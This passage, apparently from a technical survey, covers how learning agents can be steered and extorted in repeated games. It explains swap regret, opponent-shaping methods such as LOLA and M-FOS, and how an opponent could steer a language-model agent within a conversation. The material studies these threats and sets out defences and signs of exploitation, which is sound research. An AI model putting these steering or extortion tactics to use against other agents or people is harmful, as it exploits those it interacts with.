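The copy for Right therefore learns mainly from rounds in which the learner is likely to play Right. If the leader plays Down in those rounds, Mid earns 1 more than Right each time, and the copy soon recommends Mid. It hasn't accumulated the large negative total for Mid that misled the mean-based learner.

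The best version of this method has an average swap regret of at most $2h\sqrt{k \ln k / n}$. In the example, this limits the leader to 0.46 a round over 1,000 rounds and 0.05 over 100,000. The steering plan earned 0.26 and 0.80 against multiplicative weights in matches of those lengths, so the guarantee offers little protection in the short match but prevents most of the loss in the long one.

### What the guarantee leaves open

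A leader can still earn the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner, and that may be all it wants. In Chicken, any no-regret learner eventually swerves almost every time against a driver who always goes straight. This is a serious limitation, because a no-regret learner can't use the partial resistance described in the previous section. An agent that goes straight 26% of the time against a driver who never swerves has a regret of 0.26 a round, and regret doesn't count the benefit of deterring other drivers.

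Protection can also take a long time. Hartline gives an example in which the learner has very little at stake:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right if there is any chance of Up. But choosing Left by mistake lowers the learner's payoff by at most 0.01 and can earn the leader 1, so $C$ is 100. To be sure of limiting the leader to 0.1 a round, the learner needs an average swap regret of at most 0.001. If its rule must allow for any payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound above guarantees regret that low only after about 5.5 million rounds.

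The proof covers games in which each player chooses from a list of actions and knows the payoffs that matter. In games with private information or several moves, low swap regret isn't enough. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) defines a stronger condition, *profile swap regret*, for a wider class of games. In those games, an opponent can't get more than its Stackelberg value by steering a learner that satisfies this condition.

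A leader may also face several learners at once. Their moves can become correlated even without shared randomness, because they all react to the same history. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) sets out a framework for this case.

### Comparing learning rules when the opponent is unknown

A designer often has to choose a learning rule without knowing what the rule's opponents want. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) assumes that the opponent knows the rule and makes the best long-term plan against it. One rule *dominates* another if, in the long run, it earns the learner at least as much whatever the opponent's payoffs are, and more for some payoffs. A rule is *Pareto-optimal* if no other rule dominates it.

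Their analysis treats a learning rule as a menu. Each item is a set of long-run frequencies that the opponent can bring about, and the opponent picks the item it likes best. In the steering example, the menu for multiplicative weights includes an item close to "Up and Left in 50% of rounds, Down and Left in 5%, Down and Right in 45%". The menu for a rule with vanishing swap regret doesn't include this item, because a learner using such a rule would keep playing Right only if the leader played Up in at least half of the rounds in which the learner played Right.

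Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that all rules with vanishing swap regret have the same menu, and that every no-regret rule's menu contains it. They also proved that rules with vanishing swap regret are Pareto-optimal, whereas some other rule dominates multiplicative weights in large classes of games.

The smallest menu is not always best. In some contract problems, both players earn more if the learner uses a rule that the other player can steer. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal rules, and the one that dominates multiplicative weights often has substantial swap regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that designers start with the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that would benefit the learner. A designer with a good guess about the opponent's payoffs can choose additions that this opponent would pick, while keeping the no-regret guarantee in case the guess is wrong.

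### How practical steering is

A mean-based learner's behaviour depends only on the differences between its running totals, so a leader planning against a learner with three actions has to track just two numbers. Each of the leader's actions moves these numbers in a known direction, and the learner's choice changes when one total overtakes another. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the leader's best plan either has no more stages than the learner has actions or repeats a sequence of at most that many stages.

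Finding the best plan can still be very hard in large games. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis proved this for fictitious play in 2024, and Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved a stronger result for multiplicative weights in 2025. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the second result to a broad class of mean-based rules in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026). Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can always get within some fixed amount per round of the best plan, even if the leader knows the learner's rule and payoffs and can use mixed strategies.

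The proof encodes a well-known hard problem as a game in which the leader has to pick points in a network so that no two are linked. The leader first uses rounds to "activate" a point and later collects a reward for it. If the leader activates two linked points, the learner has a reason to play an action that reduces the reward.

These results offer designers little protection because they concern the best plan in the hardest games. A leader may settle for any plan that beats the Stackelberg value, and in the three-action example two stages were enough to do that.

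In zero-sum games, near-optimal steering is easy but gains little. Each round, the leader calculates the learner's current probabilities and plays a best response to them. This earns at least the value of the game, and the learner's regret limits how much more any plan could earn. In 1,000 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors, multiplicative weights with the standard learning rate has an expected total loss of at most about 133 points.

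Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis distinguish the gains an opponent makes while the learner is slowly abandoning bad actions from those it makes because the learner reacts late to changes in play. A higher learning rate reduces the first kind and increases the second. Rock-Paper-Scissors has no bad actions to abandon, so only the second kind remains.

### Steering with partial knowledge

A leader that doesn't know the learner's payoffs may need exponentially many rounds to find the Stackelberg value, because a mean-based learner responds to the leader's average play over the whole match. For example, after 1,000 rounds of Up, the leader needs another 1,000 rounds of Down to see the response to an even mixture.

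Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore have the leader make small changes to its average play and keep those that help. The leader stops at a *local* Stackelberg strategy, which no small change can improve much. Under some assumptions about the game, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions, but it grows exponentially with the precision required, which they prove is unavoidable. The leader's payoff at this strategy may be far below the true Stackelberg value, although the two are equal in the standard models of guards and attackers.

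*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader that has help, such as a program that simulates the learner. In many games, an accurate simulator lets the leader find a nearly optimal commitment in a polynomial number of rounds. If an agent's code is public, or if it runs the same software as many others, its rivals already have such a simulator.

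Handina and colleagues consider a leader that receives a possibly unreliable prediction of the learner's payoffs. In general, no strategy can guarantee the leader both nearly the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and no regret when it is bad.

Keeping payoffs secret therefore offers some protection, but opponents can infer them from the agent's behaviour. Hartline describes a way to do this in repeated auctions by assuming that bidders have low regret. Suppose higher bids would have raised a bidder's win rate by 10 percentage points and its average payment by 0.04 per auction held. If the bidder has almost no regret, a win must be worth at most about 0.04/0.1 = 0.40 to it. If lower bids would have reduced its win rate by 10 percentage points and saved 0.03 per auction held, a win must be worth at least about 0.03/0.1 = 0.30. Each alternative bid adds another upper or lower limit.

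A learner could make its payoffs harder to infer by behaving less consistently. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a learner that gives itself a regret budget and uses it to counter a leader's exploration.

### Regret against opponents that react

Ordinary regret and swap regret both measure how much more the agent would have earned by acting differently, assuming its opponent had made the same moves. This assumption makes little sense if the opponent reacts to what the agent does. For example, if both players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma use tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, they cooperate throughout. Yet each has a large regret in every round, because defecting against someone who cooperates would have earned more, and the calculation ignores the retaliation that would have followed.

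*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes *repeated policy regret* instead. It compares what the agent earned with what another strategy would have earned if the opponents had responded to that strategy's moves. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two learners with vanishing ordinary regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each and have vanishing repeated policy regret.

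No agent can keep this kind of regret low against every opponent. An opponent with unlimited memory may react to the first move for the rest of the match, as grim trigger does, and the agent can't go back and try a different first move. Liu and colleagues therefore require opponents to behave similarly after similar recent histories and limit how much the alternative strategy can change over time.

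Even then, the solution is hard to compute, because a change in one round affects the payoffs in later ones. One of the proposed algorithms relies on a powerful optimiser, another minimises a simpler approximation, and a third works directly if the opponents change slowly. In experiments with Stag Hunt, where two players do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone, minimising the new kinds of regret led to more cooperation and higher payoffs.

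### Choosing a learning rule

In a zero-sum game, or when the agent has only two actions, an ordinary no-regret rule such as multiplicative weights is enough to stop an opponent from averaging more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. The designer should avoid rules whose step size stays fixed throughout the match, because PHC-Exploiter can take points from them indefinitely.

In a general-sum game with three or more actions, a rule with vanishing swap regret is the safer default if opponents might know how the agent learns. It needs more computation and learns more slowly, so it best suits an agent that will play many rounds. In a short match against opponents that don't plan ahead, multiplicative weights may earn more. If the agent has private information or acts several times per round, its rule must meet the stronger condition of low profile swap regret.

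If the main danger is a bully, or the main opportunity is cooperation, the agent needs a rule that accounts for how its behaviour affects others, such as partial resistance or repeated policy regret. Minimising either kind of ordinary regret is the wrong goal in these cases. None of these choices settles how to protect neural-network agents, which learn from gradients that others can influence.

### How steering shows in logs

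Since a steered learner may have no ordinary regret, the designer should sort the log by the agent's own actions and calculate swap regret. In the 1,000-round example, this gives:

| Learner's action | Rounds | Leader played Up | Learner's average payoff | Best replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 550 | 91% | 0 | Right, 0 |
| Right | 450 | 0% | 0 | Mid, 1 |

The problem appears in the second row, where the learner spent 450 rounds playing an action that was clearly worse than another against the leader's play.

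If the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took, it can estimate the payoffs of the other actions as Müller and colleagues' algorithm does. The log must then record the agent's probability of choosing each action as well as the action it took, and the agent must keep trying every action occasionally.

Some swap regret is normal because every learner needs time to adapt, and because the best replacement is chosen after the fact, so luck alone makes the figure positive. In the example, even the rule built to limit swap regret could have up to 0.23 a round over 1,000 rounds, and the steered learner had twice that.

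High swap regret can also have causes other than steering, such as a change in market conditions that the agent was slow to notice. The timing of the opponent's changes helps to identify steering. A steering opponent may switch whenever the agent's probabilities reach an extreme, and may repeatedly accept small losses just before a run of large gains. The designer can also restart the agent's learning at a random round. The restart won't affect when market conditions change, but an opponent that is following the agent's running totals will have to start its plan again.

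## Training agents that influence how others learn

The previous section covered the search for learning rules that resist steering. Some researchers have instead built agents that deliberately steer other learners, mainly because ordinary learners are bad at cooperating.

### Why independent learners defect

Most of this research uses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A lone defector loses nothing and a lone cooperator loses 3. Whatever the other player does, cooperating costs an agent 1 in the current round, while the other player's cooperation is worth 2 to it. Each round counts 4% less than the one before. If the other player reacts only to the agent's last move, cooperating therefore pays only if it raises the other's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than

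$$\frac{1}{2 \times 0.96} \approx 52 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Two agents that start with random strategies rarely react that strongly to each other, so both learn to defect. Once each defects whatever the other does, neither can gain by cooperating. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), two naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, almost exactly the −2 they would get if both always defected.

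A tit-for-tat player copies the other player's last move, so its chance of cooperating is 100 percentage points higher after the other player cooperates than after it defects. A learner that faces a tit-for-tat player therefore does best to cooperate. But a naive learner has little reason to become a tit-for-tat player, because it ignores what the other player would learn from its behaviour.

### Looking one step ahead

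Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, takes that effect into account. Let $\theta_1$ be the agent's policy parameters, $\theta_2$ the other player's, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected total payoffs. A gradient, written $\nabla$, lists how quickly a payoff changes as each parameter changes. The agent works out its update in three steps:

1. It assumes that the other player will take one naive learning step, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step.
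2. It estimates its own payoff after that step as $V_1 + (\Delta\theta_2)^T\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$.
3. It moves its own parameters in the direction that raises this estimate.

With $\delta$ as the agent's own step size, the update is

$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^T\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

The first term is the naive update. The second is the shaping term, which is the product of $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ and $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$. The first factor is how much the agent gains as the other player's parameters change, and the second is how the agent's own parameters affect the direction in which the other player learns. Step 3 produces a third term, which accounts for how the other player's expected step changes what is best for the agent. Foerster and colleagues dropped it to concentrate on shaping, and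 later versions restored it.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* applies LOLA to a small bargaining game. A proposer splits 10 dollars either 5–5 or 8–2 in its own favour. The responder can reject the 8–2 split, which leaves both with nothing. Let $f$ be the chance of a fair offer and $a$ the chance that the responder accepts an unfair one. On average, the responder earns $5f + 2(1-f)a$ and the proposer earns $5f + 8(1-f)a$.

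A naive responder's payoff rises with $a$ at the rate $2(1-f)$, which is never negative, so it learns to accept everything. For the shaping term, the responder gains $5 - 2a$ per unit increase in $f$, and each unit increase in $a$ lowers the proposer's incentive to be fair by 8. If both learners adjust their probabilities directly, the responder's update is proportional to

$$2(1-f) - 8\eta\,(5-2a).$$

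At $f = a = 1/2$ this equals $1 - 32\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ it is −2.2, so the responder learns to reject unfair offers more often. The proposer becomes fairer once $a$ falls below 5/8, the same threshold below which a demand for 8 of 10 units was unprofitable under partial resistance.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents that could calculate their gradients exactly got an average reward of −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. When they had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, their average reward fell to −1.17. When a LOLA agent played against a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, which was still more than the naive learner would have got against another naive learner.

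Foerster and colleagues also tested whether a second-order agent, built on the assumption that its opponent uses LOLA, could do better than LOLA. Against LOLA it earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 that LOLA earned against a copy of itself. They took this as a sign that there would be no arms race, but noted that a method with a wider search than gradients allow might still exploit LOLA.

The *Coin Game* tests the same dilemma with neural networks. A red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins of either colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they could read the other agent's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them from its behaviour.

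### Shapers that expect too much

LOLA can also make both players worse off. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues showed this in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), using a game in which two riders face opposite ways on a tandem and push with forces $x$ and $y$. The first earns $2x - (x+y)^2$ and the second $2y - (x+y)^2$, so each wants to push forwards, but both suffer if their forces don't cancel out.

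Naive learners settle where $x + y = 1$, which gives them an average payoff of 0. Two LOLA learners with step size $\alpha$ can settle only where

$$x + y = \frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$ this is 4/3, and the average payoff falls to −4/9. Each rider pushes harder because it expects the other to ease off in response, but neither does.

Letcher and colleagues' alternative, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number $p$ between 0 and 1 and recalculates $p$ at every step. Without the shaping term, SOS would be the same as LookAhead, an older method that anticipates the other player's step but doesn't try to influence it. SOS makes $p$ small enough that the update never points against LookAhead's, and shrinks it further close to where naive learners would stop. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable resting point if it starts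 close enough to one and takes small enough steps. It earned 0 in the tandem game and did about as well as LOLA in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

This stability leaves SOS learners open to exploitation. In the bargaining game, the SOS update can't point against the LookAhead update, so an SOS responder never learns to reject unfair offers. In the tandem game, a LOLA learner exploits an SOS learner. Two designers choosing between the methods therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both would do better if both chose SOS than if both chose LOLA, but each does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses.

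LOLA and SOS also assume that the other player is a naive learner, which is false whenever two of them meet. *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a Cooperative AI Foundation article from the team behind a rival method, describes one way to correct this, which is to model the other player as a LOLA learner, then as a learner that expects LOLA, and so on. This recursion doesn't always converge. *COLA* (2022) avoids it by learning the update steps directly, but still looks only one step ahead.

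### Shaping over many updates

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed the derivatives altogether. Their method, M-FOS, treats the other player's whole learning process as a game in its own right:

1. Both players play a full repeated game with fixed policies.
2. The other player updates its policy by its usual rule.
3. M-FOS looks at both policies and chooses its own policy for the next repeated game.
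4. After 100 such updates, M-FOS adds up its payoffs, and a standard optimiser adjusts the rule that it used in step 3.

M-FOS can therefore accept losses now for gains many updates later, and it needs no formula for how its opponent learns. To train two M-FOS agents together, Lu and colleagues started by training each against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with the other M-FOS agent. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) later applied a simplified form of the method to larger games.

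The table shows average payoffs per round from Lu and colleagues' tournament. In their version of Chicken, each player gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if both go straight and crash. If only one swerves, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1.

| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma: first, second | Chicken: first, second |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, naive | −1.98, −1.98 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| LOLA, naive | −1.30, −1.52 | 0.94, −0.97 |
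| LOLA, LOLA | −1.09, −1.09 | −85.96, −85.96 |
| M-FOS, naive | −0.51, −2.14 | 0.97, −1.03 |
| M-FOS, LOLA | −0.73, −2.09 | −0.94, 0.87 |
| M-FOS, M-FOS | −1.01, −1.01 | −0.01, −0.01 |

The result against LOLA in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the optimiser, and Lu and colleagues report the better result from two. A genetic algorithm, which tries random variations and keeps the best, found the strategy that exploits LOLA. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, ended near mutual cooperation, with scores of −1.03 for M-FOS and −1.02 for LOLA. LOLA's resistance to other gradient methods was therefore weak evidence of whether a wider search could exploit it.

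Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids second derivatives in a cheaper way. An *advantage* is how much better an action turns out than the player's average action in the same situation. Where an ordinary learner reinforces an action in proportion to its own advantage $A_1$, this method uses

$$A_1 + \beta\,H\,A_2,$$

where $A_2$ is the other player's advantage from the same moves, $H$ is a running total of the agent's own past advantages, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. If the match has gone well for the agent, it favours actions that help the other player, and if it has gone badly, it avoids them. The other player then does well after treating the agent well, and learns to repeat whatever it did. The method assumes that the other player chooses actions more often the better they pay, and that the agent can estimate those payoffs.

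### Where shaping becomes extortion

A naive learner could guarantee itself a score of −2 by always defecting, but it scored only −2.14 against M-FOS. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating often, then alternated between an extortionate strategy and defection. The learner changed its strategy in small steps, so it was still cooperating when each spell of defection began. LOLA's shaping, by contrast, had left the naive learner better off than mutual defection would have.

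Lu and colleagues then removed the slow steps by training M-FOS against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and plays a near-perfect best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and the two players' payoffs fell close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as in Press and Dyson's extortion. If the opponent cooperated in every round, M-FOS must have cooperated in about 71% of them. The opponent would have averaged −1.58, and M-FOS's gain over mutual defection would have been about three times its opponent's.

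*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that training M-FOS, an opponent-shaping method, against naive learners commonly leads it to exploit them, while training it against another M-FOS agent leads to reciprocity. A shaper's cooperation with copies of itself is therefore poor evidence of how it will treat other learners.

In the Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each, and two PPO learners scored 4.25 each. The PPO learner scored much lower against M-FOS than against another PPO learner, even though M-FOS had taught it to take more coins of its own colour.

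In Chicken, LOLA tends to go straight after its first update because it expects its opponent to swerve, as most learners do. When two LOLA agents play each other, both go straight and, judging by their score, crash in about 86% of rounds. Between LOLA and M-FOS, the advantage went to whichever agent committed first. M-FOS starts from a random policy, so by the time it can choose one, LOLA is already going straight and M-FOS does best to swerve. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its first policy too, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

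### Agents that can predict each other

LOLA agents learn to cooperate in repeated games, where each can respond to the other's last move. A single-round game has no previous move to respond to, so *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* instead gives each agent a prediction of how the other will play against it.

Two such agents could go on predicting each other's predictions forever. The study therefore requires each to ignore its opponent and act independently at least some small share $\varepsilon$ of the time, set at 0.1%. Suppose agent A uses its prediction with probability $s_A$. Let $u_A$ be its chance of cooperating when it acts independently, $r_A$ its chance after predicting cooperation and $t_A$ its chance after predicting defection. Its overall chance of cooperating is then

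$$c_A = (1-s_A)\,u_A + s_A\left[r_A c_B + t_A(1-c_B)\right],$$

and the same formula with the letters swapped gives $c_B$.

For example, ε-GroundedFairBot, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$ regardless of its prediction, and otherwise copies the move it predicts its opponent will make. When two of them play each other, their probability of cooperating, $c$, must satisfy $c = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)c$. The only solution is $c = 1$, so both always cooperate. If $\varepsilon$ were 0, the equation would reduce to $c = c$, which wouldn't determine what they did. Against an agent that always defects, ε-GroundedFairBot cooperates only with probability $\varepsilon$, so it is hard to exploit.

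The study then tested whether agents could learn such policies. The agents played 1,000 rounds of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, updating their policies after each round. Each scored 30 if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 40 and the other scored 0. Naive learners that started with random policies ended up always defecting. Those that started close to FairBot cooperated at first, but their cooperation began to break down after a few hundred rounds. Against an opponent that is only close to FairBot, unconditional cooperation scores slightly higher than copying, because copying can lead to retaliation. The learners therefore gradually stopped using their predictions, which made it advantageous to defect against them.

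LOLA learners cooperated reliably. Their average payoff was highest, at 29.8, when they expected the other player's step size, $\eta$, to be about three times their own, and fell to 23.9 when they expected it to be 30 times their own. SOS gave similar results. When $\eta$ equaled their own step size, two LOLA learners earned almost the same, 29.2 and 28.7, but learned clearly different policies. The one with the higher payoff had a significant chance of defecting when it acted independently. Their payoffs also kept fluctuating, a sign that each was still trying to take advantage of the other.

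### Why Chicken is harder

The study's version of Chicken paid 30 each for swerving, 40 and 0 if only one driver went straight, and −30 each for a crash. Naive learners ended with one driver always going straight, for an average of 20. This table shows what a LOLA driver earned, depending on both drivers' values of $\eta$:

| Driver's $\eta$ | Opponent's $\eta$ = 1 | Opponent's $\eta$ = 3 | Opponent's $\eta$ = 10 |
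|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 |
| **3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 |
| **10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 |

Choosing 3 is best or nearly best against every opponent in the table, so two designers would probably both choose it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives their agents almost the full benefit of cooperation. In Chicken, it gives each agent about 21, hardly more than naive learners get and well below the 30 from mutual swerving. Each agent tries to get the other to swerve, and predicting each other doesn't determine which of them should.

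Both drivers can even end up going straight. In the study, this happened at high values of $\eta$ with the first-order versions of LOLA and SOS, which estimate the effect of the other driver's next step from its current slope. A driver should swerve whenever the other's chance of swerving is below 75%. If both are going straight, though, each predicts that the other is about to start swerving. A large $\eta$ exaggerates the predicted change, so both keep going straight and crash.

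SOS was designed to prevent this overconfidence, but it only checks that its update agrees with LookAhead's, which relies on the same wrong prediction. Versions that recalculated payoffs after the predicted step avoided this outcome. With intermediate values of $\eta$, mutual swerving was the most likely result for two LOLA drivers. In Lu and colleagues' tournament, the −100 payoff for a crash may have had the same effect as a large $\eta$, because the predicted step grows with the payoffs.

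### Cooperation from varied training partners

Researchers have since looked for shaping that needs no special update rule. A *sequence model* is a neural network that reads a history and predicts what comes next. If it is trained against many kinds of opponent, it can learn to identify each new one and adjust during the match without changing its parameters. Researchers call this kind of adjustment *in-context learning*.

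In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent with five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible result of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced.

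The agents were trained with either A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, or Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a model to predict actions, observations and rewards. It uses the model to simulate 15 rounds ahead, makes actions with better simulated results more likely, and then retrains the model on the new games. With either method, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

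Weis and colleagues explain this with a mechanism that Meulemans and colleagues had proposed in 2025 for agents that shape one another, and they tested it in stages:

1. An agent trained only against fixed opponents learned to find a best response to each one during the match.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by making cooperation the frozen agent's best response while taking most of the benefit.
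3. They trained two of these extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, first within a match and then across training.

The third stage worked for PPI agents. Pairs of A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point.

Two ablations, which repeat an experiment with one part removed, also support the explanation. Agents that never met the fixed opponents learned to defect. Agents also learned to defect when they could see at the start of each game what kind of opponent they faced and didn't need to work it out.

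### Is mutual extortion the cause?

The stages show that each step of the mechanism can occur, but not that the mechanism caused the cooperation in mixed training, where agents never went through separate stages of adapting, extorting and being paired. Early in mixed training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of a match and then cooperated more, which fits the mechanism but is weak evidence for it.

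A simpler explanation also fits both ablations. Some fixed opponents reward cooperation. If their replies depended only on the agent's last move, about one in eight would react strongly enough to make cooperation the best response. An agent that learns to look for such opponents and cooperate with them might do the same with another learner, because it can't tell learners from fixed opponents. Labels would let it distinguish them and treat learners differently, and without fixed opponents it would never learn this behavior. Pairing two agents from the first stage would help decide between the explanations. If they already cooperated, mutual extortion wouldn't be necessary for cooperation.

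The ablation without fixed opponents is also harder to interpret for PPI than for A2C. PPI agents normally start by learning from 200,000 games between fixed opponents, which Weis and colleagues replaced with random moves in the ablation. The PPI agents therefore lost both their varied opponents and their early examples of how players respond to each other.

The term "extortion" also covers quite different results. In the second stage, the new A2C agent earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The PPI agent earned about 0.9, which was more than its opponent but less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

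Weis and colleagues suggest that varied training partners could also lead large language models to cooperate, because these models already learn in context. Their evidence comes from small networks in one game, where both players gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In Chicken, two players who pressure each other to give way could just as well crash.

### Language-model agents

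Two 2025 papers apply shaping to language models: *Opponent shaping in LLM agents*, by Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, and *Learning robust social strategies with large language models*, by Piche and colleagues. Weis and colleagues group the first with M-FOS, as methods that plan across several of the other player's updates. They group the second with LOLA and Advantage Alignment, which model the other player's update explicitly.

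In a matrix game, M-FOS sets its next policy by choosing a few probabilities. Setting a language model's policy this directly would be infeasible because the model has billions of parameters. In the Coin Game, M-FOS instead takes the record of the last match as input and gives its playing network a short list of numbers to condition on, which is closer to what a language-model agent could use.

If a language model adjusts its behaviour during a conversation, an opponent can try to steer it within that conversation, without waiting for the next training run, just as the extortionate agents steered the frozen sequence model. A designer should therefore treat a frozen language model with a long memory as a learner. The small-network experiments don't show how easily current models can be extorted this way.

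### When to use a shaper

Shaping is most useful when the other agents keep learning, the designer can train against realistic copies of them, and some outcome is better for both sides than the one naive learners reach. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma meets all three conditions. M-FOS also needs a great many training matches, which rules out training against real opponents when mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars.

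A shaper is a poor choice against an opponent that doesn't learn. In Chicken, LOLA may keep going straight against a driver who can never swerve, because it is designed on the assumption that the other player will respond to pressure. Two designers who might both use shapers in a game like this should first agree on whose agent yields, or at least test every pairing for crashes.

Several signs suggest that a shaper is exploiting its partners instead of cooperating with them:

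- The partner earns less than its security level, as the naive learner did at −2.14.
- When the partner cooperates more, the shaper's payoff rises by much more than the partner's.
- The shaper answers defection with defection, but answers cooperation with cooperation only most of the time. Tit-for-tat would return it every time.
- The partner's cooperation rises and falls in cycles, and the shaper defects most just after each peak.
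- The shaper earns about the mutual-cooperation payoff against copies of itself and clearly more against weaker learners.

Changing the agent's goal can prevent the problem. When the M-FOS team rewarded their agent for the average payoff of both players instead of its own, it led every opponent they tested to full mutual cooperation. But designers can change only their own agent's goal. Against someone else's shaper, the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests detecting extortion and then refusing to play, reporting it, or punishing it at some loss to oneself. People sometimes punish extortion this way, but the team saw none of the ordinary learners that M-FOS trained against do so.

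## Testing an agent for both earnings and exploitability

An agent can pass one test and fail another. A shaper may cooperate with copies of itself but extort every other learner. An agent that wins heavily against weak opponents may lose to a rival trained to beat it. Designers therefore need to decide what they require of an agent before they choose its test opponents.

### What to require

*A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) sets three requirements for an agent in a two-player repeated game. The first and third allow a small shortfall, $\varepsilon$.

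1. *Targeted optimality.* The designer names a class of opponents. Against any of them, the agent must average at least what a best response would earn, minus $\varepsilon$.
2. *Auto-compatibility.* Two copies of the agent must reach a *Pareto-efficient* outcome, which means that no other outcome is better for one of them without being worse for the other.
3. *Safety.* Against anyone at all, the agent must average at least its security level, minus $\varepsilon$.

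The designer has to name a class of opponents because no agent can learn the best response to every possible opponent. The agent also gets an initial period of exploration, since a single early move can make the best result unattainable, as a defection does against grim trigger.

Powers and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets all three requirements when the named class consists of opponents that draw every action from the same fixed mixture. With two players, it works roughly like this:

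1. The agent plays one action for a set number of rounds and then a different one for just as long. A copy does the same, but an opponent with a fixed mixture is very unlikely to produce this pattern by chance.
2. If the opponent seems to be using a fixed mixture, the agent plays a best response to it.
3. Otherwise, the agent assumes that it has met a copy. The two try to settle on the plan with the highest total payoff that gives each at least its security level.
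4. If the opponent doesn't keep to such a plan, the agent plays whatever guarantees its security level.

In Chicken, two copies would settle on mutual swerving, for a total payoff of 6. Auto-compatibility alone wouldn't ensure this. It rules out crashes, but it allows one driver to go straight while the other swerves. That outcome is also Pareto-efficient, because any change that helps the swerver hurts the other driver.

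Safety can even invite bullying. As Powers and colleagues point out, a driver who knows its opponent will always guarantee its own security level does best to go straight every time. The partial resistance described earlier deters such drivers, but it fails the safety requirement because the agent averages about a quarter of a point less than its security level against a driver who never swerves. Resisting for a fixed number of rounds meets the requirement in a long match, since the lost points become negligible on average, but a bully who knows how long the resistance will last can wait it out. A designer who wants lasting deterrence in a game like Chicken therefore has to accept a larger $\varepsilon$ and should state its value.

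### Three ways to measure exploitability

In a small zero-sum game, a computer can calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly by searching for the opponent's best reply. Caen and colleagues did this for their test opponents in Leduc Hold'em and got values from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds a hand. They used a weaker test for the safety of their own agent, StratFormer, which they played against an equilibrium strategy. It earned 0.05 big blinds a hand less than the equilibrium strategy did on the same deals. An equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit its opponent's mistakes, so this result can greatly understate StratFormer's exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock breaks even against a uniformly random player, but its exploitability is 1 because an opponent who always plays paper wins every round.

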